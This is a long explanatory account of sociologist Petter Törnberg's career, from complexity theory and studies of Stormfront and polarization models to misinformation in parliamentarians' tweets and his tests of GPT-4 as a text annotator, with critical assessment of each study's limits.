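# Petter Törnberg's career and research, from complex systems to language models

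## Training at Chalmers and the move to Amsterdam

Petter Törnberg is Associate Professor in Computational Social Science at the University of Amsterdam, according to his staff page as of 2026. The page lists social media, AI, polarization, online radicalization and misinformation among his subjects. He works at the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), part of the Faculty of Science. He trained in complex systems research at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden. Since 2023 he has also used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as research tools.

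A complex system is one whose overall behaviour arises from the interaction of its parts, so nobody can work it out by studying a single part. A flock of birds is the usual example. Each bird adjusts to its neighbours, and together these adjustments make the flock turn and fold, without any bird leading it or planning its shape.

Researchers study such systems with agent-based models, computer simulations in which many individual agents follow set rules and the researcher observes the pattern they produce together. In a traffic model, each car speeds up when the road ahead is clear and brakes when the gap closes. After enough steps, jams form, even though no rule specifies them. In his doctoral thesis, *Worse than Complex*, Törnberg (2017) recalls that when whole classes of students each built a traffic model on whatever assumptions they found reasonable, almost every model produced congestion.

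The wider field is computational social science, the study of society with digital data and computational methods such as network analysis, text analysis and simulation. Törnberg has used all three methods, and has spent much of his career arguing about what researchers can learn from them.

Chalmers' publication list for Petter Törnberg starts in 2011 with a piece on complexity methods for sociological theory. He wrote it with Anton Törnberg, a sociologist at the University of Gothenburg who has remained a co-author since. When Umeå University announced their joint seminar, it described Anton as having a background in sociology and Petter as having one in computer science and complex systems.

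In 2014 Petter Törnberg earned a licentiate, a Swedish research degree about halfway to the doctorate, with the thesis *Innovation in Complex Adaptive Systems*. He started from the crises of finance, energy and climate, which he saw as one interconnected "meta-crisis". He argued that several disciplines were struggling with it because hardly anyone had worked out what complexity entailed, although everyone agreed that the systems involved were complex. The opponent, the outside examiner who questions the candidate at a Swedish defence, was Justus Uitermark, a social scientist with whom Törnberg later wrote many papers in Amsterdam.

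Törnberg completed his doctorate in 2017 in the division of Physical Resource Theory at Chalmers, where Claes Andersson supervised him. Chalmers brought in David Byrne of Durham University as opponent for his thesis, *Worse than Complex*. Byrne was a fitting choice because he had helped develop the "complex realism" that Törnberg relies on throughout. Complex realism combines complexity science with critical realism, a philosophy which holds that social structures are real and have effects of their own, even though people know them only through theories.

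### Complicated, complex and wicked

In the title of a 2014 paper, Andersson and the two Törnbergs asked whether societal systems were "complex or worse". Petter Törnberg answered "worse" in the title of his thesis. He thought a society was a different kind of thing from a flock, whereas complexity scientists, especially those around the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, tended to treat it as a messier system of the same kind.

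He distinguishes between "complicated" and "complex", which people often use interchangeably. A car is complicated because its parts differ, each has its own job, and they meet at fixed points. A mechanic can therefore take out one part, test it alone and know what it will do when it goes back in. A flock of birds is complex because its parts are simple and much alike, and its behavior depends on how they interact. A simulation with a few rules per bird explains the flock rather well, while dissecting a bird explains very little about it.

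Cars and flocks also follow the same rules for long enough to be studied. Törnberg takes the idea of a "short run" from Herbert Simon, the economist and organizational theorist. It is a period long enough for something interesting to happen but short enough for the rules to stay fixed. For traffic, the short run lies between minutes and hours. In a few seconds, little happens beyond the movement of pistons. Over years, the roads, vehicles and regulations change, and a model of the rush hour no longer applies.

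Society combines the two qualities, and Törnberg holds that this makes it a distinct kind of system. People and organizations are specialized, like the parts of a car, and they interact en masse, like birds. But they also have their own aims, and they notice and respond to the patterns their interaction produces, which changes those patterns. The rules governing their interaction change as fast as the interaction itself, so there may be no short run in which the rules stay fixed. Törnberg calls such systems "wicked", a term he takes from the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who in 1973 described "wicked problems" as ones that lack a definitive formulation and that nobody can be sure of having finished.

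Törnberg takes one of his examples, obesity, from the complexity researcher David Lane. New farming methods produced a surplus of cheap calories. Food companies found ways to earn more from the surplus, eating habits changed and obesity rose quickly. The diet and drug industries responded with products that sold very well but, according to Lane, had no visible effect on the epidemic. Lane was writing in 2016, before the current generation of weight-loss drugs. Each firm responded sensibly to what the others had done, and no one directed the overall process.

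The argument is conceptual and has weaknesses. Törnberg and Andersson sort systems into seven classes on a plane whose axes are complicatedness and complexity, but Törnberg offers no way to measure either. He concedes that one boundary depends on the observer, since a family or a workplace is only "sub-wicked" because it is still small enough for a person to comprehend. The scheme is more useful as a warning about tools, because it shows that isolating variables to explain society treats it as a car, while simulating it treats it as a flock. Törnberg advised using several methods, expecting each to catch only part of the matter, and joining the results in a narrative.

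Törnberg was blunt about the limits of simulation, the tool closest to his own training. Different mechanisms can produce the same pattern, so a model that reproduces a pattern shows only that its mechanism could be at work. A model that fails to reproduce it doesn't rule the mechanism out either, because in a real society the mechanism operates alongside many others. The sociologist Peter Hedström had dismissed models without data as fictions. Törnberg replied that pursuing realism adds detail until nobody can tell why a model behaves as it does, and that a good simulation is closer to a thought experiment run on a computer. This position is convenient for a modeller because thought experiments are hard to refute with data, but for the same reason they cannot establish much about any particular society.

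### One simulation and fifty million posts

Two of the five papers in the thesis apply the programme. Petter Törnberg wrote both with Anton Törnberg, who received his doctorate in sociology from Gothenburg in March 2017. Anton's thesis, *The Wicked Nature of Social Systems*, draws on some of the same joint work.

The first concerns free social spaces, sheltered settings where people with unpopular politics can talk among themselves. Scholars of social movements had mostly studied what happens inside these spaces. In *Modelling free social spaces and the diffusion of social mobilization*, Törnberg and Törnberg (2017) asked how such spaces affect the spread of protest through the surrounding society.

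Their model is a network of people with one dense cluster in it. Protest spreads by "complex contagion", which means that a person joins only when the number of active neighbours reaches a threshold above one. Members of the cluster have a bias towards the protest, so their threshold is lower. In an invented example, an ordinary person joins after three acquaintances have joined, and a member of a squat joins after two. Once a few squatters join, their friends quickly reach their own thresholds because most of them know one another, and soon the whole squat is active. The protest has enough participants to spread through their outside ties to the rest of society only after this happens.

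Clustering alone changed how the protest spread, and its effect depended on how radical the group was. A strongly biased group starts a protest easily but has trouble spreading it further, so it lacks outside contacts and a very tight inner circle hinders it. A group only slightly more radical than its surroundings needs dense ties to start a protest at all, but after that the protest spreads readily.

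Kevin Gillan, a sociologist at the University of Manchester and an editor of the journal that had published the paper, responded to it sympathetically in *What might formal modelling tell us about the spread of radical behaviours?* (2017). He recognized an old frustration of activists in the result, since the groups that most need outsiders are often the hardest for outsiders to join. He also found a gap in the model, which contains only one message for people to adopt or not. In real politics, messages compete, as a vote for Trump does with a vote for Clinton. Gillan noted that the two modellers had not claimed to prove anything, only to offer a way to think through possibilities that are hard to judge by intuition.

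For the other study, *Combining CDA and topic modeling* (2016), Petter Törnberg gathered over 50 million posts from Flashback, a large Swedish discussion forum, and ran a topic model on them. A topic model is a statistical procedure that groups words that tend to appear in the same texts. One group might contain "veil", "school" and "ban". The researcher does not supply categories in advance, and the procedure does not use the meanings of the words.

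Petter and Anton Törnberg asked how hostility to Islam and hostility to feminism connected in the forum's discussions. They used the topics to find the parts of the forum worth reading. Anton then read these using critical discourse analysis (the "CDA" of the title), which examines how language sustains relations of power. In the thesis, Petter objected to charting topics over time, as many analysts would, because a topic is a product of the algorithm and such a chart shows the history of something that does not exist.

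*Muslims in social media discourse* (Törnberg and Törnberg, 2016), a companion paper on the forum, found that posters portrayed Muslims as a uniform outgroup associated with violence and extremism. Earlier studies had found similar portrayals in newspapers and broadcasting, often in milder form, and the two researchers called the forum an "online amplifier". The resemblance is good evidence that the forum shared themes with the established media. The researchers also thought it likely that the forum made public debate more polarized, but the resemblance is weaker evidence for this, and showing it would require data on the wider public.

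### Amsterdam and the limits of computation

In his thesis, signed in Gothenburg in February 2017, Törnberg thanked colleagues in the sociology department at the University of Amsterdam. Around the end of that year, Andersson and Törnberg presented their classification of systems to readers in policy and design in *Wickedness and the anatomy of complexity*. The article lists both Chalmers and the Amsterdam department as his affiliations, so 2017 is the best estimate for his arrival. It doesn't give his job title. An undated page of the research group CSS Amsterdam lists him as Assistant Professor in sociology, but he may have started at another rank.

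After the move, he used the argument of his thesis to challenge the field he had joined. *The limits of computation* (Törnberg and Törnberg, November 2018) criticized research with Big Data, the vast records that phones and online services generate. According to the paper, "computational social science" had mainly meant simulation in the previous decade, but now it increasingly meant analyzing those records, and some of its advocates hoped for something like a physics of culture. The records appealed to researchers because they seemed raw. Unlike a survey answer, which is produced for a sociologist, a retweet seemed to be simply something that a person did.

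The two researchers denied that such data were raw. Their best example is the retweet, whose history they took from the media scholar Alexander Halavais. Twitter users first passed on each other's messages by an informal convention, which later became a button. Researchers then observed messages cascading through the network, and some took "virality" as a sign that online behaviour was instinctive and herd-like, although they were partly measuring the effect of the button.

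The two argued that computation cannot correct for this as if it were a measurement error, because the human behaviour does not exist separately from the platform. Companies test even minor design choices on their users, and researchers cannot readily see the rules or the commercial interests behind them in the data they receive. Counting also assumes that the thing counted stays the same, while the meaning of a word or gesture online changes quickly and differs between groups. They summarized the problem as digital life becoming easier to count and harder to interpret. A pattern that predicts clicks also need not explain anything. They thought social scientists should not accept this, even if a company that sells advertising can.

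They presented no data of their own, though some of their claims about platforms needed it. They claimed that owners can shape users' behaviour "with unprecedented precision", but supported this claim about effects mostly by pointing to the companies' testing methods and commercial success. Their point about the button does not depend on such data. They called for a critical computational social science that would keep context and interpretation in the work, rather than rejecting computational methods. In *For a heterodox computational social science* (2021), Törnberg and Uitermark sharpened the criticism, writing that the field helps to legitimize digital capitalism much as neoclassical economics legitimizes neoliberalism.

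In November 2020, Törnberg won a Veni grant for further research on platforms. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) awards these grants to researchers in the first years after the doctorate. It funded 162 of 1,127 applications in that round, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Veni grants for 26 UvA and Amsterdam UMC researchers* (2020). In his project, "Seeing the city through digital platforms", he asked how services such as Airbnb and Yelp affect conflicts over urban places, and who wins and loses as a result. He held the grant at the Amsterdam Institute for Social Science Research (AISSR), where he had also worked on the 2018 critique.

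The later steps are harder to date because the official pages overlap. One undated University of Amsterdam biography lists him concurrently as Assistant Professor at the ILLC, Associate Professor in Complex Systems at Chalmers, and senior researcher at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland. It mentions the Veni, so it dates from the end of 2020 or later. An earlier copy of his staff page, University of Amsterdam's *Dr. K.P. (Petter) Törnberg*, includes work from 2025 and still lists him as Assistant Professor in Computational Social Science. The current page includes work from 2026 and lists him as Associate Professor. He therefore moved from the social science institute to the ILLC between late 2020 and 2025, and was most likely promoted at Amsterdam in 2025 or 2026. The Complexity Science Hub's *Petter Törnberg*, a short undated profile, adds that he heads a research unit at Amsterdam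 called AI, Culture & Society.

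## Research on online extremism, polarization and platforms

After his move to Amsterdam, much of Törnberg's work concerned how digital media affect politics. In the standard account, the harm came from echo chambers, groups in which people mostly meet views like their own. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had argued around the turn of the century that people who hear only one side grow more extreme because nobody tempers their views. Researchers still dispute how to define and measure echo chambers. Törnberg questioned the theory's more basic assumption that political talk online is an exchange of arguments. Much of it looked to him like people showing whose side they were on.

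### Twenty years of Stormfront

Petter and Anton Törnberg studied 20 years of discussions on Stormfront, an online forum for white supremacists nicknamed the "murder capital of the racist Internet". The dataset for *White supremacists anonymous*, one of their articles on the forum, contained 10,172,069 posts from 99,988 members. They combined computational analysis with close reading, as they did with the Swedish forum Flashback.

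Törnberg and Törnberg (2021), in *Wake-up call for the white race*, examined how members interpreted the election victories of Barack Obama in 2008 and Donald Trump in 2016. Each victory changed whom the far right could regard as an ally or an enemy. Members presented these changes as opportunities for action, even though they could have treated Obama's victory as a plain defeat.

In *White supremacists anonymous*, the two examined how the 2008 election affected activity and recruitment on the forum. They also compared the emotions of people who joined straight after the election with those of long-standing members. This comparison roughly separates the emotions people brought to the forum from those that years of membership may have added. They concluded that the forum served as an emotional refuge.

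In *Inside a White Power echo chamber* (2022), Törnberg and Törnberg traced how members' language changed as they settled into the Stormfront community. They drew on Émile Durkheim, who held that shared rituals bind a community, and the sociologist Randall Collins, who applied the idea to everyday encounters. Interviewed by Justin Hendrix for *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to "Maelstrom" of Societal Division* (2022), Petter Törnberg agreed that Stormfront was "to some degree" very clearly an echo chamber, but questioned the idea that its members were persuading one another with one-sided arguments. He saw them building a "sense of we" through language and storytelling.

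The two brought this work together in a book, *Intimate Communities of Hate* (2024). One chapter, *Situating Stormfront*, criticizes both the optimists, who saw the internet as a public sphere for debate, and the pessimists, who saw it as an echo chamber. They argue that both views reduce politics to opinions that people reach by rational discussion. A later chapter for another volume, *From Echo Chambers to Digital Campfires* (2025), describes posting as a ritual that binds members against an outgroup. Repeating a slogan that everyone on the forum already knows conveys no information, but it marks the writer as one of the group.

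Other researchers had already found that such places need not be sealed off. In *Echo Chambers Exist! (But They're Full of Opposing Views)*, Bright, Marchal and colleagues (2020) found plenty of opposing views on a radical-right website, where members brought them up to undermine them. If outside views help to hold a group together, exposing its members to more of them is unlikely to break it up.

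The emotional account is persuasive as a description but less convincing as an explanation of extremism. Members of hobby forums bond too, so bonding alone cannot explain why some people on Stormfront went on to violence. The researchers also had to infer feelings from what people chose to write under pseudonyms.

Studying changes in language among long-term members has a further limitation, because it leaves out those who quit. In *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, Törnberg (2026) later found that users of r/MensRights, a Reddit community, were more likely to leave if their language was far from the group's typical language. Such departures can make a community sound more uniform even if nobody in it changes. He built the argument on Thomas Schelling's classic model of residential segregation, in which neighbourhoods divide sharply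 although no resident insists on living only among their own group.

### A model in which contact divides

On Twitter and Facebook, by contrast, most research had found a good deal of contact between political camps. "The main problem is that we just aren't finding any echo chambers", Törnberg said in the University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022). Some people, including the Facebook executive Nick Clegg, had taken the weak evidence for filter bubbles as a reason to doubt that social media polarize at all. Törnberg thought this didn't follow, because platforms could polarize people in some other way.

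Törnberg's work on polarization starts from affective polarization, the dislike and distrust between political camps, as distinct from disagreement over policy. Many political scientists trace it to sorting, the process by which other differences line up with party. Two neighbours who vote differently may still support the same football team or attend the same church, which sometimes puts them on the same side. If team and church also predict the vote, neighbours who vote differently will tend to be divided on those too. In 2021, Törnberg, his former supervisor Claes Andersson and two other colleagues published a model built around partisan identity in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*. In *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting*, published in the journal PNAS in 2022, Törnberg asked how digital media could cause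 the sorting.

The model has few rules, which Komuro (2025) restates step by step in *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics* to combine them with a model of disease. Every agent belongs permanently to one of two parties. It also holds an opinion on each of several topics. These opinions are random at the start, so no opinion is initially associated with either party. Each agent is connected to its neighbours in a network.

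At each step, the computer picks one agent and lists others it could interact with. The key parameter, γ (gamma), sets how many of these come from the whole network instead of the agent's own neighbourhood. At γ = 0 all contact is local, and at γ = 1 the agent may meet anyone in the network. Törnberg argues that digital media raise γ.

The agent then chooses one person from the list, and it prefers people like itself. In Komuro's version, the similarity of two agents is

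(*c* × *same party* + *number of shared opinions*) / (*c* + *n*)

where *same party* is 1 or 0, *n* is the number of topics and *c* is the weight of party membership. Komuro uses five topics and lets party count as much as two opinions. A fellow partisan who shares two of the agent's opinions then scores 4/7, while an opponent who shares three scores 3/7. The chance of choosing someone is proportional to this score raised to the power *h*, for homophily, the tendency to interact with similar people. If *h* is 1, the odds favour the partisan by only 4 to 3. At Komuro's setting of 32 they are about 10,000 to 1.

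Finally, the agent copies one opinion on which it and its chosen partner differ. Every interaction makes the two agents more alike, because agents never change an opinion to distance themselves from an opponent.

Polarization is then the average agreement between members of the same party minus the average agreement between members of different parties. It is about 0 when opinions are unrelated to party and 1 when each party is unanimous and the two parties share no opinions.

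Agents can end up in two camps even if they only copy one another. Törnberg gives the example of a Republican in Mississippi. If this person has only local contact, they have a limited choice of people to learn from, some of them Democrats, and the neighbourhood develops a culture that crosses party lines. A Mississippi Republican may then have more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican. The national parties remain internally varied, and local loyalties cut across the partisan conflict.

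If the same Mississippian can meet people from all over the country, there is always a Republican somewhere who is a closer match than the Democrat next door, so the Mississippian copies that Republican instead. As other Republicans and Democrats do the same, each party grows more alike across the country and local ties between the parties weaken. Which opinion ends up with which party can be an accident. If an opinion happens to be slightly more common among Republicans, copying within the party makes it more so, which makes Republicans still more similar and more likely to copy one another. Even preferences for cars and football teams can become partisan in this way.

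Törnberg told Hendrix that Facebook had tried to increase interaction across the partisan divide after 2016, and that according to his model this could intensify the conflict.

How far the result can be trusted depends partly on homophily. According to Komuro, long-distance contact accelerates polarization only once *h* exceeds a critical threshold. Agents in Törnberg's model can meet anyone but learn mostly from people like themselves, so part of the echo chamber remains in the form of selective influence. The model also leaves out feelings. It produces sorting, and Törnberg relies on political science for the further claim that sorted people come to dislike each other. Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman (2025) modelled feelings directly in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, and found that polarization follows when hostility to the other group is stronger than favouritism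 towards one's own. Törnberg's warning in his thesis about the limits of simulation also applies to his model.

### Hostile contact and the question of cause

Törnberg later looked for conflict in real interactions. For *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation* (2026), Anna Keuchenius, Törnberg and Justus Uitermark studied the Dutch dispute over Zwarte Piet ("Black Pete"), Sinterklaas's helper, whom white people traditionally play in blackface. Opponents regard the character as a legacy of colonialism and racism, while supporters see the criticism as an attack on a Dutch tradition. The researchers collected more than 400,000 tweets on the subject from December 2017 to May 2019 and classified users as supporters or opponents based on their posts.

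They then drew the network in several ways. When they counted retweets, only 3.5% of ties crossed between the camps, which looks like a pair of echo chambers, but 64.5% did when they counted mentions, where one user names another in a tweet, which looks like a lively debate. This explains much of the disagreement among earlier researchers, some of whom had used retweets and others mentions.

Neither count measures whether people are being friendly, so the three researchers trained an algorithm on about 6,000 hand-labelled mentions to classify whether a user was endorsing or attacking the person mentioned. By this measure, 81.6% of the ties between camps were negative and 96.6% of those within camps were positive. A third of the supporters of Zwarte Piet had at least one negative tie to another user, compared with 18% of the opponents, and a small, very active group of supporters accounted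 for much of the hostility.

I would not lean on the exact percentages.

The human coders often disagreed about whether a mention was hostile, with agreement of 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The algorithm also received each user's predicted camp as an input, so it could learn that messages between camps tend to be hostile and apply this to unclear cases, which would push the figures towards the paper's conclusion. The researchers also counted every retweet as positive, and about 80% of the positive ties rested on retweets alone, so the harmony within camps is partly a product of the coding. They cite a study of Canadian politics in which Anatoliy Gruzd and Jeffrey Roy labelled tweets across party lines by hand and found roughly half of them hostile, which is still a lot but well short of four-fifths.

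Keuchenius and her colleagues present their result as evidence for the 2022 model. It fits the model's premise that opponents meet online, but it fits the mechanism less well, because the model's agents never fight, while most interaction between the camps in the Dutch data is fighting. The paper is closer to an older sociological idea, which they take from Georg Simmel and Lewis Coser, that conflict with outsiders strengthens solidarity within a group. Axel Bruns, a media scholar and long-standing critic of the echo chamber theory, also attributes the problem to too much connection in *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation* (2026).

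None of this establishes that social media made people more hostile in the first place. In *Affective polarization in the digital age*, Nordbrandt (2023) used Dutch panel data, which follow the same people over time, and found no support for the hypothesis that using social media raised affective polarization. The results instead suggested that polarization affected social media use. However, *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports that most studies link heavy digital media use to more polarization.

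Experiments on exposure to the other side also conflict. In one that the review covers, Twitter users became more polarized after seeing opposing views, as Törnberg would expect. In another, two months of news from the opposing side on Facebook reduced affective polarization. The Facebook result doesn't refute his model, which concerns contact with people rather than news outlets, but it is evidence against a general rule that exposure increases polarization. Törnberg told Hendrix that science could not settle the question completely, because nobody can observe the same society without its media.

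Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, compared two waves of the American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey. He measured affective polarization as the gap between a person's ratings of the two parties. On both Facebook and Twitter/X, people with a wide gap posted about politics most often. Political posting fell overall between 2020 and 2024, but its link with polarization grew steeper, especially on Twitter/X. Hostile people may be drawn to posting, or posting may make people hostile; the results are consistent with both.

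Facebook, YouTube and Twitter/X lost reach in the meantime, while TikTok and Reddit grew modestly. The share of people using no social media rose by about 12 percentage points among those aged 65 and over and about 7 points among those under 30. The average number of platforms per person fell only from 2.69 to 2.61, with overlapping margins of error, so this alone is weak evidence that people were moving away from social media.

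The largest shift was on Twitter/X. In 2020 Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 percentage points in posting, and by 2024 Republicans had a modest lead. Democrats still visited the site but posted far less. The swing of roughly 50 points is an estimate, because respondents reported only broad categories such as "multiple times per day", which Törnberg converted into assumed numbers of posts. Even if the swing were much smaller, a researcher who used tweets from both years to measure public opinion would have mistaken what was mostly a change in who posted for a change in what people thought.

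### How platforms see society

In *Seeing Like a Platform* (2025), Törnberg and Uitermark, an urban geographer, take a broader look at the companies that set the rules for online interaction. The title recalls James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, a study of how governments simplify society so that they can administer it. Törnberg and Uitermark start from a similar premise, that people in power need abstractions because nobody can manage the social world in all its detail. They argue that people in the industrial age pictured society as a machine whose parts planners could arrange from above, and that digital technology has led people to picture it instead as a complex system that organizes itself. In their view, whoever sets the rules of interaction can steer such a system without giving orders.

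Ride-hailing illustrates the difference. A taxi dispatcher tells drivers where to go, while a ride-hailing company can raise the fare in one district and let drivers decide, which each of them will experience as a free choice. Törnberg had made a related point to Hendrix in 2022, when he said that platforms can change local rules and algorithms but don't know what the overall outcome will be. He did not think Twitter wanted a polarized society.

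The book partly criticizes the complexity approach he was trained in. His thesis treated complexity as a property of flocks and traffic, and cautioned researchers about extending it to society. The book adds that complexity is also a way of thinking that serves the people who run platforms. Somewhat ironically, it was published in a series that, as Hendrix (2025) notes in *'Seeing Like a Platform'*, encourages social scientists to adopt a complex systems approach.

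Törnberg and Uitermark examine cases that include cities, the hacker collective Anonymous and the platform economy. They wrote a chapter with Emiel Rijshouwer and Willem de Koster on how Wikipedia combines self-organization and bureaucracy. Wikipedia is a good example of order without a central planner, but a weaker guide to corporate power, because a non-profit foundation hosts it and volunteers write many of its rules. Commercial platforms also exercise fairly direct control when they ban accounts or set fees. The thesis therefore works best as an account of one style of control among several, and it would be hard to test as a claim about a whole era. Törnberg developed the theme in a 2025 article on artificial intelligence and the state.

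### Misinformation in 32 million tweets

Politicians also adapt to the rules of platforms, and Törnberg could compare them across countries using the Twitter Parliamentarian Database, which van Vliet and colleagues introduced in 2020. It covers members of parliament in 26 countries where at least 45% of parliamentarians were on Twitter. Most of these countries are in Europe, but they also include the United States, Canada and Australia. Because the database tracks named people, it contains everything they posted while it was running, and researchers can link each message to a party and its record in government.

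In *When Do Parties Lie?* (2025), Törnberg and Juliana Chueri, a political scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, used 32 million of these tweets, from 8,198 parliamentarians between 2017 and 2022. They asked whether misinformation is linked to populism in general, meaning politics that sets a pure people against a corrupt elite, or to the radical right in particular.

They scored each party on the factuality of the sites it linked to. The tweets contained about 18 million links, mostly to Twitter itself, and 2.9 million remained after they removed links to social media. They matched these against Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of news outlets and a Wikipedia list of fake news sites, which together covered 582,148 links, or about one in five. They converted each rating to a number from 0 for "very low" factuality to 1 for "very high", and averaged these numbers to get each party's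 score. A party that linked equally often to outlets rated "low" (0.25) and "high" (0.75) would score 0.5. As a check, a coder who did not know the ratings read 250 of the linked articles and found most of those from low-rated outlets misleading or false.

Across 177 parties, the combination of populism and a right-wing position predicted a low score, but neither did by itself. Among parties with no populist rhetoric, left and right shared equally reliable sources. Among populist parties, those on the right shared significantly less reliable sources than those on the left. Radical-right parties had the lowest predicted scores of any party family, although the gap to conservative and single-issue parties was not statistically significant. One of the researchers told PsyPost, for *Political lies have a pattern*, that the finding on left-wing populists contradicted their expectations.

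The association looks solid for these countries and years, which include the pandemic. Claims about motive have weaker support. In the University of Amsterdam's *Radical right populists deliberately undermining democracy with misinformation* (2025), Törnberg says that radical-right populists use misinformation "as a tool to destabilise democracies". But in their article, he and Chueri write that it is impossible to know whether particular politicians believe what they share, and they define misinformation without regard to intent. A party may score badly because it plans to deceive, or because its members trust the partisan outlets they read.

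A link-based measure also misses false claims that politicians make in tweets without links, and it counts the accurate stories that low-rated outlets sometimes publish as misinformation. To avoid these errors, researchers would have to judge the text of millions of messages in many languages, which Törnberg and Chueri thought recent advances in language processing might make possible.

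## First uses of language models, for labelling texts and simulating users

Törnberg started testing large language models (LLMs) on political tweets in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an interview with Apt (2024), *Computational Social Science at the ILLC*, he said of earlier work in his field: "We looked at the structures of interaction and threw out the content." Researchers who saw a network split in two reported an echo chamber without knowing what people in either half were saying. This can be misleading, as in the dispute over Zwarte Piet, where retweets and mentions gave opposite pictures. With LLMs, researchers could interpret the messages themselves, in quantities that no team could get through by hand.

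In the same interview he called his approach "heterodox". He treats data as a form of capital and asks what the usual methods leave out. Many of those methods come from the technology industry, and social scientists often find a theory to fit them afterwards. He also repeated his criticism that the field helps to legitimize digital capitalism, but thought that abandoning powerful methods because of the ideology around them would not be "very strategic or productive". This argument is practical, but a researcher who labels tweets with a company's model depends on companies for both the data and the tool used to analyze it.

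### Guessing a politician's party from one tweet

Annotation means assigning texts to categories so that researchers can count and analyse them. Researchers used to pay assistants or online crowd workers to do this, or they trained a supervised classifier, a program that learns a category from texts people have already labelled. An LLM can do it zero-shot, from written instructions alone. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) reported that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on tweets and news articles, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

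Studies of this kind usually treat the labels of trained human coders as correct. No model can then outperform the coders, because every disagreement counts as the model's mistake. If the coders take a sarcastic tweet at face value and the model detects the sarcasm, the model is marked wrong. A supervised classifier may be marked right for making the same mistake as the coders, because it was trained on their labels. Törnberg avoided this problem by asking which party the politician who wrote a tweet belonged to, since the answer is on public record.

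*ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, Törnberg's April 2023 preprint, drew on the parliamentarian database that he later used with Chueri. He took 500 tweets that US senators posted in the two months before the 2020 election, half from each party. He left out replies, retweets, tweets with links and tweets under 100 characters. He prompted GPT-4 to make an educated guess at whether the senator was a Democrat or a Republican, even when the tweet didn't contain enough information to tell. Some tweets gave almost no indication of party, such as one lamenting the death of a friend.

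Two political scientists got the same instructions, as did ten crowd workers for each tweet. Törnberg hired only from an elite class of crowd workers and rejected anyone who failed control questions such as "If one thing is certain, I am a Democrat!" In a trial without such strict checks, the workers had done no better than chance.

GPT-4 was more accurate than every individual human and than the crowd's combined answer. Its labels were also more consistent. Reiss (2023) had warned in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification* that ChatGPT's randomness could make its labels unreliable. Törnberg objected that Reiss had not compared ChatGPT with people, and found that GPT-4's labels agreed across repeated runs far more than the human coders' labels agreed with one another. This comparison is a little unfair to the humans, because five runs of one model are more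 like one coder repeating the job than like five different coders.

The preprint grew into an article, *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, published online in September 2024 and in a 2025 issue of *Social Science Computer Review*. Törnberg funded it from his Veni grant. For the article, he used three experts with doctorates as coders and added two supervised classifiers. One was BERT, an earlier language model that he trained further on 5,000 tweets from each party. The other, Naive Bayes, classifies a tweet only by which words it contains. Random guessing would label about 250 of the 500 US tweets correctly.

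| Coder | Accuracy | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.934 | 467 |
| Experts, majority vote | 0.860 | 430 |
| Crowd workers, most common answer | 0.854 | 427 |
| BERT | 0.808 | 404 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.792 | 396 |

GPT-4 classified 37 more tweets correctly than the experts' majority vote did. Törnberg also read through the failures and found no tweet that GPT-4 got wrong but the human coders agreed on correctly. Both supervised classifiers failed on a tweet that accused Vice President Pence of holding a "superspreader event". Anyone who follows politics knows that a Republican would hardly describe a Republican rally that way, but the words themselves aren't specific to either party.

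Most of the humans misclassified a tweet that praised Down Syndrome Awareness Month and described the vital role that people with Down syndrome play in their communities. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed Democrat, probably because they associate Democrats with support for disadvantaged groups. GPT-4 correctly answered Republican. Asked for its reasons, it connected the subject to the party's opposition to abortion. The tweet does not mention abortion, so a reader has to know that opponents of abortion often speak up for people with Down syndrome, a condition that doctors can detect before birth.

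Törnberg cautioned that such an explanation may be a rationalization with little connection to how the model reached its answer. GPT-4 also had an even chance of getting any single tweet right by luck. The example illustrates what the model might be doing, but the 467 correct answers are better evidence that it does something similar.

He then repeated the test elsewhere, covering 11 countries in all, with the two largest parties in each. GPT-4 was the most accurate in every country, though its lead was not always statistically significant. It did best in the United States and worst in Sweden, where politicians on Twitter mostly stick to personal topics. It did better on tweets from Turkey and Poland than on British ones, so language alone doesn't explain the differences between countries. The comparison with BERT is harder to trust outside the United States, because the only version Törnberg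 names was trained on English text. If he used it everywhere, it was a weak baseline for tweets from Turkey and Poland.

### How far the result reaches

Party membership is a good test because it is a matter of record. That also makes it an unusual thing to label, since social scientists mostly want to know whether a text is populist, hostile or misleading, and there is no record to check those labels against. Törnberg acknowledged that success on his task might not carry over to others.

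GPT-4 may also have seen the tweets during training. They had been public for more than two years when he ran the first test, and a model that recognizes a senator's words can name the party without interpreting them. He added a check on randomly selected users whose affiliation is not public, which makes recall a less likely explanation. But this check lacks the main test's advantage of a public record of party affiliation.

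Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues at Aarhus University (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Chatbots Are Not Reliable Text Annotators*. They asked LLMs whether tweets from American news outlets were political, and whether they contained an "exemplar", a person mentioned in relation to the story. DistilBERT, a small supervised classifier, beat GPT-4 on both tasks. With a generic prompt and no examples, GPT-4 found only about one in ten of the exemplars. The group advised social scientists against using ChatGPT for serious annotation.

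In February 2025 Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues revised the paper and retitled it *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators? Sometimes*. Three coders had now labelled every tweet. GPT-4 matched DistilBERT at identifying political content but still did badly on exemplars, and the group now advised caution.

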